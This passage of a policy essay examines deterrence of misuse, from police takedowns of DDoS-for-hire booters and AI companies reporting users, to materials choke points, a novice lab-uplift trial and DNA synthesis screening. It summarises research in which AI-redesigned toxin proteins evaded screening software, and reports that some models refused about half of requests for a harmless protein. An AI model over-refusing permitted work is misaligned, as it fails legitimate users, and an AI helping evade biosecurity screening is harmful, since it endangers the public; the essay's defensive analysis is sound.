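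This evidence has limits. Extra police on a street also stop some crimes directly, so part of what looks like fear of capture is denial. The finding about sentences applies to those that are already long, so it doesn't mean that penalties could be abolished. Nagin lists the effect of shorter sentences among the questions that still need research. People's estimates of risk often affect how much they break rules, but Tyler notes that this isn't always the case.

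### Police action against sellers of attacks

The best digital test concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month. Police believe many customers are minors, some of whom want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy servers to count attacks by booters, which unknowingly bounced traffic off the decoys to reach their victims. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and a rising trend, and found five periods when attacks stayed well below the level the model predicted. Each coincided with a known event. The last row of the table comes from a separate comparison between Britain and the United States.

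| Event | Type | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hackers' forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | Closure of a marketplace | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | Sentence | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | Takedown of one seller | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other events, October 2018 | Sentence, among other things | −40% | 8 weeks |
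| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | Takedown of many sellers | −32% | 10 weeks |
| British police buy warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Warning | Growth stops in the UK | 7 to 8 months |

Collier and colleagues conclude that sentencing had no consistent effect, although it looks effective here. The vDOS sentencing made no significant difference to attacks on the United States or Germany, and other events around the time of the Mirai sentencing may have contributed to the fall in attacks then. Severity doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. The young man sentenced over vDOS received a suspended term. The operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, had been sent to custody for 24 months that April, and no significant fall followed. Two cases are weak evidence, and none of these sentences was harsh enough to show what a very long one would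 do.

Collier and colleagues found the dips first and matched them to events afterwards. Their timeline has about a dozen events in under three years, so a dip could fall near one by chance. This is one reason they are cautious about cause and effect. The differences between countries offer some reassurance. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia, where offenders have less reason to fear extradition. (The figures are for the victims' countries, but many attackers choose victims in their own country.) In the Netherlands, attacks rose by 146% for four weeks, presumably in revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

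Some attackers moved to another booter. The FBI closed two of the three largest, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp et al., 2019) found that one of the seized booters had registered a spare domain six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, that domain was among the million most visited sites. From March 2019 the booters' own published attack counts grew again, while the decoys still showed little growth. Collier and colleagues believe that sellers were switching to a kind of attack that doesn't pass through servers like the decoys, in which case the decoy data would make a change of method look like a fall in crime.

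### Taking them down again

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters. In May 2023 they seized another 13. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared four sets of attack data in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave of seizures but recovered within about six weeks. The drop may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The second wave had no significant effect.

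About half of the first group of booters came back, typically within a day, and all of the second group did. The revived sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. The number of attacks did not fall permanently, apparently because new booters or other methods met the demand. Customers could also still use two large booters that survived both waves and accounted for more than half of the attacks that sellers reported.

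The operations did change how people saw the risk. Five years earlier, users of HackForums had mostly mocked the British police as unskilled. Now more of them discussed the chance of arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, which made every real booter look riskier. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, though interest collapsed after about a week.

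Twenty-three booters never returned. Two of their operators openly gave up, and one of them advertised for freelance programming work. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed sellers. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that takedowns would still be worthwhile if they turned booters from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for serious criminals.

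Police have since focused more on customers. In April 2026, forces in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to identified users, as The Brussels Times reported in *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). They also seized 53 domains but arrested only four people. The seized databases covered more than three million accounts, so even the warnings reached at most about one account in forty. In September, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, a booter with a reported 550,000 users. According to Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026), they had already seized one of its domains in 2022. The business then carried on for almost four more years.

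### Warnings to people who are searching

The British adverts in the table appeared when someone in the UK searched Google for terms related to booters. The adverts carried the message that the attacks are illegal. Attacks on both the UK and the United States had been rising during 2017. While the adverts ran, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on the UK began rising again a few months after the campaign ended.

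The British result comes from comparing one country with one other. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) tested seven later campaigns by comparing the six European countries where they ran with six similar countries that had none. Using more than two million recorded attacks, they found mixed effects and concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. The British result may have been partly luck, or the adverts may have worked better when they were new.

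A national campaign also misses attackers in other countries. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country, so adverts shown to Dutch users could not have reached the people behind the rest.

Experiments with warnings on the website itself have had clearer results, at least for some users. Moneva and Leukfeldt describe one by Prichard and colleagues (2021) that used a website offering "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in for illegal material. Some warning banners halved the number of visits. This is evidence of deterrence at that site, but the experiment counted visits only there, so it cannot show whether the people who turned back went to another site.

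In several experiments, researchers left computers open to intruders and showed a warning banner to those who got in. The banners did not reduce the number of first or repeat intrusions, though some intruders left sooner. Critics point out that the researchers couldn't tell people from automated programs, which warnings can't deter.

Collier and colleagues think that fear of capture does not explain why the successful warnings worked. In their view, the booter trade depends on a widely shared belief that the attacks are harmless and practically legal, and the adverts undermined that belief among newcomers. If so, similar warnings would do little to deter people who already know they are planning a serious crime, such as someone who asks an AI model for help with a poisoning.

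### What punishment requires

Before the authorities can punish an attacker, somebody must have a record of the attack, the record must lead to a person, that person must be within their reach, and they must choose to act. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If those chances are 90%, 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance of punishment is 9%, and perfect records would raise it only to 10%. If the attacker is out of reach, it is zero, however good the records are.

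Booter customers are unusually easy to trace. Vu and colleagues logged 2.7 million visit sessions to the seized sites and found that only about 2% came through a public proxy, a relay that hides the visitor's address. None came through Tor, a network that hides users more thoroughly. An address gives investigators a place to start, although it identifies an internet connection rather than a person. Sellers also leave records. The investigation that led to one arrest in 2018 began with an operator's account at a web security company, which he had linked to his Google account.

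A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record with an AI company. Investigators then depend on records from other steps of the attack, such as a purchase of chemicals or a login to the victim's network. This is one reason for suppliers of synthetic DNA to keep records of their orders.

Some attackers are hard to deter even when everyone knows who they are. Government hackers, for example, work for the state that would have to arrest them. In 2018, American prosecutors charged twelve Russian intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. The main risk to such people is being arrested if they travel abroad. Other states can impose sanctions on the government itself or retaliate against it, but this takes political will as well as proof.

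Criminals in a country that tolerates them have similar protection, but it can end, as it did for hijackers when Cuba made hijacking a crime.

An attacker who expects to die has no reason to fear prison. In the sum, q × L disappears and only p × G is left, so a defender can discourage the attack only by making it likely to fail. Capturing the attacker beforehand still prevents the attack. Helpers who plan to survive can still fear punishment, so a plot that needs them is easier to deter.

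### Reports to the police

In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the risk of being caught after each failure sharply reduced the attacker's chance of ever succeeding. Reports from AI companies and suppliers could create such a risk.

The legal duty to report is strongest for the crimes that are easiest to recognise. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes it to police, but services don't have to search for it. The law also allows, but doesn't generally require, a provider to give the contents of messages to the authorities without a warrant if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify police when they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety,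 though it is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

Under EU law, businesses that sell chemicals used in homemade explosives must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. A transaction can be suspicious if, for example, the buyer cannot explain the intended use or wants an unusual quantity.

AI companies mostly set their own thresholds for reporting users to the police. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that human reviewers could refer a user to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, it had closed an account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, because staff saw no imminent and credible plan. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then said it would make its referral criteria more flexible.

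A lower threshold would catch more cases like this one, but it would also get more innocent people reported to the police. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning a serious attack. Software flags 90 of them, along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the innocent users and keep 81 of the 90 planners. The company reports about 1,080 people, more than nine in ten of them innocent.

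A mistaken report can seriously harm the person reported. In 2021, Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

The usual reply is that a report to the police should lead to further inquiry, and that the harm of a false one depends on how they respond. A letter like those sent to booter customers does little damage if it reaches the wrong person, while an armed raid could be disastrous. Companies can also let users appeal and publish how many reports they make, so outsiders can judge whether the threshold is reasonable. These measures don't eliminate false reports, and a company that fears blame for the next shooting has a reason to send more of them.

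Privacy is a separate objection that would apply even if every report were accurate. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent thoughts that they never act on. If they expect a stranger to read these conversations, some will stop asking for help. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Defenders of reporting answer that a company can limit human review to conversations that software has flagged for serious violence. That protects most users, but the software still has to scan everyone's conversations.

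Supplier reports raise fewer of these problems. A seller sees an order and a stated purpose, not someone's private thoughts, and most people with an innocent reason to buy large amounts of an explosive ingredient can explain it. Reports from AI companies are also easier to avoid. Once users know that the company hosting a model may report them to the police, more careful attackers can switch to an open-weight model, and the attackers who stay on hosted models will tend to be impulsive or poorly informed.

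## When the knowledge is public but materials and skill are not

An attacker who switches to an open-weight model may get instructions for making a poison, but not the ingredients, equipment or practical skill. Each batch uses up materials that someone must supply, so restricting materials can remain an effective barrier long after the instructions have spread.

Advice from AI models is becoming easier to copy. *Small models, big threats* compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year (Puri, 2026). Puri acknowledges that high scores don't guarantee that a model is useful. But if the trend continues, coaching that now requires a company's servers will run on an ordinary laptop, where nobody can withdraw it.

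### Two closed suppliers

The clearest natural experiment comes from the illegal drug trade. Methamphetamine makers in the United States knew how to produce the drug but depended on ingredients that legitimate companies also used. In 1995 the federal government closed two large suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients illegal producers used nationwide. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects of the closures.

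| Outcome | Change after the closure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | −35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

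Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. Hospitals, treatment centres and police keep separate records, so such large and sudden changes in all three are hard to explain without the closure. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so the benefit was mainly to health.

The market recovered because the closure removed two sellers but left the recipe and the demand in place. Other suppliers had a strong reason to step in because customers were willing to pay three times the old price. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compares the episode with a heroin shortage in Australia, where the country's geography allowed police to cut off far more of the supply.

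Later American controls also had mixed results. In the mid-2000s, states and then Congress limited retail sales of a key ingredient. Police found far fewer small drug laboratories over the next few years, but the number began rising again after 2007, and large producers in Mexico supplied much of the market. Moving production out of American homes still had some value because the laboratories injured and killed children and public officials, according to the White House drug policy office, ONDCP (2010).

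The comparison with AI misuse is imperfect. A drug maker needs ingredients every week, and suppliers compete for the business. Hardly anyone makes a living by supplying would-be poisoners, so their supply might take longer to recover from a disruption. But a poisoner may need only one purchase and can wait 18 months for it. The 1995 case also involved a one-time closure, a weaker measure than a permanent check at every supplier.

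A temporary barrier can be worth having if defenders use the time. IFP makes this argument for controls on synthetic DNA, which would delay attackers while governments prepare vaccines and protective equipment. Those preparations could take years. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the rollout was the fastest in history.

### The skill that instructions leave out

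An attacker needs more than materials. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the term's use in the natural sciences to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on learned practices as well as explicit methods. Researchers disagree about how much the need for such knowledge still protects against biological weapons.

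Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a lack of hands-on skill remains a major obstacle to making biological weapons. Her main evidence is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists in Russia designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce it. The designers had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years, bringing the total to five.

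Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not notice that one of their habits makes an experiment work. Some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks better instructions from an AI model don't replace either kind of knowledge, and that a novice can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

Even moving small amounts of liquid takes practice. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts at it. A companion essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, multiplies the chances of success at each step of a project. With seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. An AI model that made one step certain would raise this only to about 1.6%.

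The calculation is for an attacker who gets one try at each step. With two independent tries, each step has a 75% chance of working and the whole project has a 13% chance. Retrying steps can therefore help more than good advice on a single step. But practice uses up materials, so a supplier who questions repeat orders also makes skill harder to acquire.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. They divide it into abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or finding out why something failed, and argue that a model can give guidance on each in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, but he learned enough from the internet to do difficult chemistry, partly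 by working through his own failures. Brent and McKelvey consider that work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a known virus from purchased DNA and judged the guidance accurate, but no novice tried to follow it in a laboratory.

Neither historical case settles the matter. The Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon on a military scale, which is harder than making a small amount, and its staff had no AI model to consult when something went wrong. Breivik's case shows that one untrained person could succeed, but it is known because he succeeded, and it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals rather than living organisms, which can die or become contaminated at every stage. The two sides differ most over whether a novice can ask the right questions and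 recognise a bad answer, which an experiment can test.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest such experiment is a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that can block questions about dangerous biology.

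For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resembled the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

| Result | Language models and internet | Internet only |
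|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The models did not measurably help people complete the core tasks, but successes were so few that two more in the language-model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

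In an analysis chosen after the trial, the researchers combined results from all five tasks and estimated that access to a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success, but a larger effect on the average task is unlikely. Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

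If a gain of 1.42 applied separately to each of Olvera's seven steps, the chance of completing the project would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. But there was no sign in the trial that gains multiply this way. The estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, about the same as for a single task. This may be because the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, but nine successes are too few to tell.

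The results partly support both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates were 27% with models and 12% without. Both groups of novices did far worse, so the work was harder than specialists had thought. But growing cells, which supposedly requires a mentor, was easier than expected even without AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show some of what a text leaves out.

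Bad advice was another reason the models helped so little. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, found frequent errors in the participants' conversations with the models. A model from 2026 gave correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model had chosen the wrong materials and method. Some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was therefore a weakness of the models, which is at least partly fixed in newer ones.

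Participants also got less help from the models than the models could give. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Novices gain much more on purely digital tasks. A study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

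The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It can't show what current models would do, and no published randomised trial has yet tested 2026 models in the laboratory. It also did not test whether novices could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even a higher success rate would not have shown that they could complete the whole route. The IFP essay predicts that the trial will probably be the last of its kind to find no substantial effect. Its writers campaign for controls on synthetic DNA and work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for the trial, but the reanalysis gives their prediction some support.

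### AI agents at the edge of the laboratory

Agents could also reduce the need for skill by doing the digital work themselves instead of coaching a person through it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) identifies the "build" phase as the point where a digital design becomes something physical. RAND has tested how close agents can bring a user to that point.

In one test, eight models had to design DNA for a benchtop machine to make, coding for either a harmless fluorescent protein or part of an influenza virus. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that older models consistently made an error that would have ruined the product, while three newer ones reliably avoided it. Researchers also built an older model's harmless design, with minor changes to its instructions, and bacteria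 carrying it glowed green. The test shows that a digital design can work in the laboratory, but trained people did the physical work.

Four of the models refused every request involving influenza. Two of them also refused about half of the requests for the harmless protein. RAND's researchers warned against treating these refusals as effective protection, because they had not seriously tried to get around them.

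In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents could choose and run specialised software for designing proteins and predicting how viruses change. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could run the software, but not consistently, and often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to steer them.

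These tests suggest that the digital part of the expertise barrier is eroding faster than the manual part. Experienced scientists also still find manual work hard to hand over to AI. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), twelve scientific practitioners who do laboratory work or fieldwork described experiments too valuable to risk on an AI error, and know-how that AI could not match. An attacker might accept more mistakes than these careful professionals would.

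### What makes a good choke point

A choke point is a step that nearly every version of a misuse route requires and that few parties control. The IFP essay describes a search for one in biological attacks, conducted with research partners, that assessed more than 200 places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. The essay identifies synthetic DNA as the most promising, for three reasons that can serve as criteria elsewhere.

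An attacker could get around restrictions on a laboratory animal used to study one family of viruses by choosing a different pathogen. Restrictions on synthetic DNA would be harder to avoid, because almost all ways of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic require it.

A DNA order reveals something about the buyer's intent, because the supplier can check both the buyer and the sequence. An order for pipettes looks the same whether it comes from a hospital or a terrorist.

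Controlling the sale of a material achieves little if people can easily replace it. Hobbyists can mix a common growth medium for bacteria at home, but long pieces of accurate DNA require specialised production, and only about 200 companies worldwide sell them.

The drug ingredients did badly on the last criterion, because new supplies reached producers within months. Buying them was also weak evidence of intent, since manufacturers of ordinary medicines bought them too. Synthetic DNA could become a less effective choke point as benchtop machines for making it improve. IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important choke point, because an attacker who already has one doesn't need to build its whole genome.

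Skill meets two of the criteria, since nearly every route requires it and it is hard to replace, but it has no supplier who could refuse to sell it. Governments can still make it harder to acquire. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls can leave a secret weapons programme with incompatible equipment from several sources, which forces its staff to experiment more. The prospect of an inspection or police raid can also make a programme stop work and move its equipment. These measures work better against states and organised groups than against a person working alone.

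Controls on materials are useful whichever side is right about tacit knowledge, but if AI makes skill easier to acquire, they must stop a larger share of buyers to give the same protection. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 2% of them have the skill, and suppliers stop 80% of those who try to buy the materials. Four people end up with both the skill and the materials. If AI coaching doubles the share with the skill, eight people do, and suppliers would have to stop 90% of buyers to bring the number back to four.

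## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Suppliers have to recognise dangerous buyers to turn away 90% of them. Companies that make DNA to order can do this by screening, which means checking the customer and the requested sequence before shipping. A few companies started screening voluntarily more than 20 years ago, and in November 2026 the United States made screening a condition of federal research funding.

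### One order, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000.

The supplier's software compares the order with a database of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under a 2024 White House framework, suppliers had to check every run of 200 nucleotides, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. This order has 1,301 overlapping runs of that length. The framework would have shortened the run to 50 nucleotides in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Shorter runs catch smaller pieces of a dangerous genome but raise more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches with harmful ones.

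The supplier also checks the customer. Staff may look up the buyer's employer and publications and compare the buyer's name with sanctions lists. US government guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, extends this check to everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, so ordering through a reputable purchasing department doesn't exempt an unknown end user.

If the software flags an order, a person has to decide what the match means. Many flagged orders are innocent. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need part of a dangerous virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a "standards war" in 2009 over a proposal to skip this step. Two of the largest manufacturers wanted to rely on an automatic comparison with a preselected list, which they would keep up to date. This would have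 been faster and cheaper but would have caught fewer dangerous orders. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers dropped the plan within months.

The supplier then ships the order or refuses it, but a refusal doesn't stop another supplier from filling it. Companies have drawn up their lists of dangerous sequences independently, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could try several companies in the hope that one list has a gap.

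If a company reports a refused order to the police, the customer can face consequences beyond the refusal. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 and then worked out a reporting procedure with the FBI, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Epstein and colleagues note that companies still find reporting difficult because their customers expect them to protect valuable designs.

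Finally, the supplier keeps a record, so investigators can trace the buyer if someone later misuses the DNA. Records could also reveal a suspicious set of orders that looked harmless one at a time, but only if somebody can compare records from different companies. The geneticist George Church proposed a clearing house for this in 2004, and early efforts to build one are under way.

### What the checks cost

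The sequence check costs almost nothing because free software can compare thousands of nucleotides a second. The customer check costs more because staff have to look people up. A study cited by IFP put the cost at $14.04 per customer for a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate.

A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. Checking a one-time customer by hand therefore costs 7% to 20% of the order price, and an AI-assisted check costs 0.6% to 1.7%. Checking regular customers costs less per order if the supplier doesn't repeat the whole check. A credential shared among suppliers would save more, since a researcher who uses three suppliers now has to pass three separate checks.

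The accuracy result is encouraging, but the number of skilled impostors who get through matters more. Dangerous buyers are so rare that a reviewer could be right about almost every customer and still miss every dangerous one.

Even cheap screening puts a supplier at a disadvantage if its competitors skip it, because the supplier pays for the screening while everyone benefits from preventing an attack. Falling prices make this worse by leaving less money from each sale to pay for screening. The materials for the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and less than $1,000 today.

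The return looks better for society as a whole. IFP reports an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million. Most of the gain comes from avoided pandemics, so the estimate depends on the likelihood of an engineered pandemic, which nobody can measure.

### Does one unscreened supplier undo the rest?

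On one view, screening is only as effective as the least strict supplier. If 199 of 200 suppliers screen their orders and the other ships anything, the attacker orders from that one.

The IFP essay rejects this view. An attacker who doesn't know which supplier that is has to take a chance, and a wrong guess may bring a visit from the police. The essay's authors, whose employer Sentinel Bio funds and promotes screening, built a model of this in 2025 with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. It moves an attacker through four stages, with a probability for each move:

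1. Fear of being caught may put the attacker off before ordering, or the police may intervene.
2. The attacker gets the DNA by identifying a supplier that doesn't screen, by picking one by luck, or by getting an order past a supplier that does.
3. A supplier that catches the order may report it to the police.
4. An attacker who fails but is still free and willing tries again.

In the model, patchy coverage gives very little protection, and going from 10% to 20% hardly helps. Protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. The essay sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030, provided attackers can't easily tell which ones do.

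Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and each catches 90% of dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier gets through if the supplier doesn't screen (20%) or if it screens and misses the order (80% × 10% = 8%), so 28% of dangerous orders get through. An attacker who needs three such orders to get through, each sent to a randomly chosen supplier, succeeds with probability 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or 2.2%.

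If a refusal has no consequence, the attacker can try again. When each order has a 72% chance of being refused, the chance of getting at least one of five orders through is 1 − 0.72^5, or 81%. An attacker who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen can always get an order through.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage. In the fourth column, half of all refusals lead to the attacker's capture.

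| Suppliers that screen | One order, one try | One order, up to five tries | The same, with half of refusals leading to capture | Three orders, one try each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | Almost 100% | 90% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% | 71% | 17% |
| 60% | 46% | 95% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% | 43% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% | 18% | 0.1% |

The steep improvement above 50% to 60% coverage appears only in the third column, where the attacker can keep trying at no risk. If the attacker gets a single try, every extra 10 points of coverage helps by the same amount. If the attacker needs three orders and gets one try at each, the first suppliers to screen make the most difference. The claim that patchy coverage is nearly worthless therefore holds only for persistent attackers whom nobody reports.

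### What the model assumes

The 2.2% figure relies on the product rule, so it is valid only if the barriers are independent. They aren't independent if one supplier fills all three orders, because the attacker then succeeds whenever that supplier doesn't screen. In that case the chance of success is at least 20%, about nine times as high.

Another assumption is that refusals have consequences. IFP's comparison with LoJack, the hidden car tracker, depends on this, because a thief who stole a car fitted with one risked arrest. If an attacker has five tries and 80% of suppliers screen, catching the attacker after half of refusals cuts the chance of success from 81% to 43%. Universal screening without reporting would cut it to 41%. Recording and reporting refused orders may therefore reduce the attacker's chance about as much as persuading the last fifth of suppliers to screen.

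The target also counts companies rather than the DNA they sell. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. An attacker would meet more screening than the average suggests at the best-known company, and less by looking for an obscure one.

Finally, the model depends on estimates of how many attackers fear being caught and how often the police catch them. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so these estimates have to be judgements. The modellers also varied deterrence and the chance of capture together with coverage when they drew their curve. If they assumed that deterrence rises with coverage, some of the curve's steepness comes from that assumption.

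The results suit the authors' campaign, because finding that patchy coverage helps little supports the case for a law, and a target below 100% looks achievable. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the simple calculation gives a similar curve for persistent attackers. But the calculation doesn't single out 80%, and the essay also says that nothing special happens there. It calls 80% a target and says that 75% is already much better than 30%.

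### What test purchases have found

Coverage today is hard to establish. IFP's figure of about 200 suppliers includes only those that sell gene-length DNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, but outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Some of the others may screen without saying so, as the coverage model requires.

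One way to test whether DNA suppliers screen orders is to place one. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian invented a company and had a fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The fragment was 78 nucleotides long, out of about 185,000, and the reporter had consulted scientists to keep the risk low. Suppliers at the time usually didn't screen pieces that short, because doing so caused false alarms.

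Almost two decades later, a 2025 study suggested that many suppliers still shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though IFP reports that the study's method was "hotly debated". Staff at Sentinel Bio also ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome, and the supplier sent it to their shared office without asking any questions.

Such tests can easily seem more alarming or more reassuring than they are. A supplier that ships a fragment to a real biosecurity organisation may have checked the customer and been satisfied, in which case the test is weak evidence of how it would treat an impostor. A fragment is also far from a working virus, and buying one may be legal. But a supplier that asks no questions cannot tell a researcher from someone planning an attack, whatever the buyer in the test intended.

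IFP says that several unpublished studies support the general finding that screening is inadequate. The essay's authors worked on one and reviewed two others. Keeping the studies private hides from attackers the weaknesses they found and leaves attackers unsure which suppliers screen, but outsiders then have to take the word of people who campaign for stricter rules.

### Redesigned proteins

Most screening software flags orders that resemble known threats. People can use AI protein-design tools to change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, so a redesigned toxin might no longer resemble the original closely enough to be flagged.

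*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., Science, 2025) tested whether proteins redesigned with AI can evade the software that screens DNA orders. The researchers used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs could not detect the variants reliably. After developers updated the software, it caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function.

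That likelihood came from computer predictions. IFP reports that in a separate laboratory experiment, researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, and these did not reliably keep their function. An attacker who evades the screening software may therefore end up with a protein that doesn't work. But the design tools in the study dated from about 2023, and newer ones may work better.

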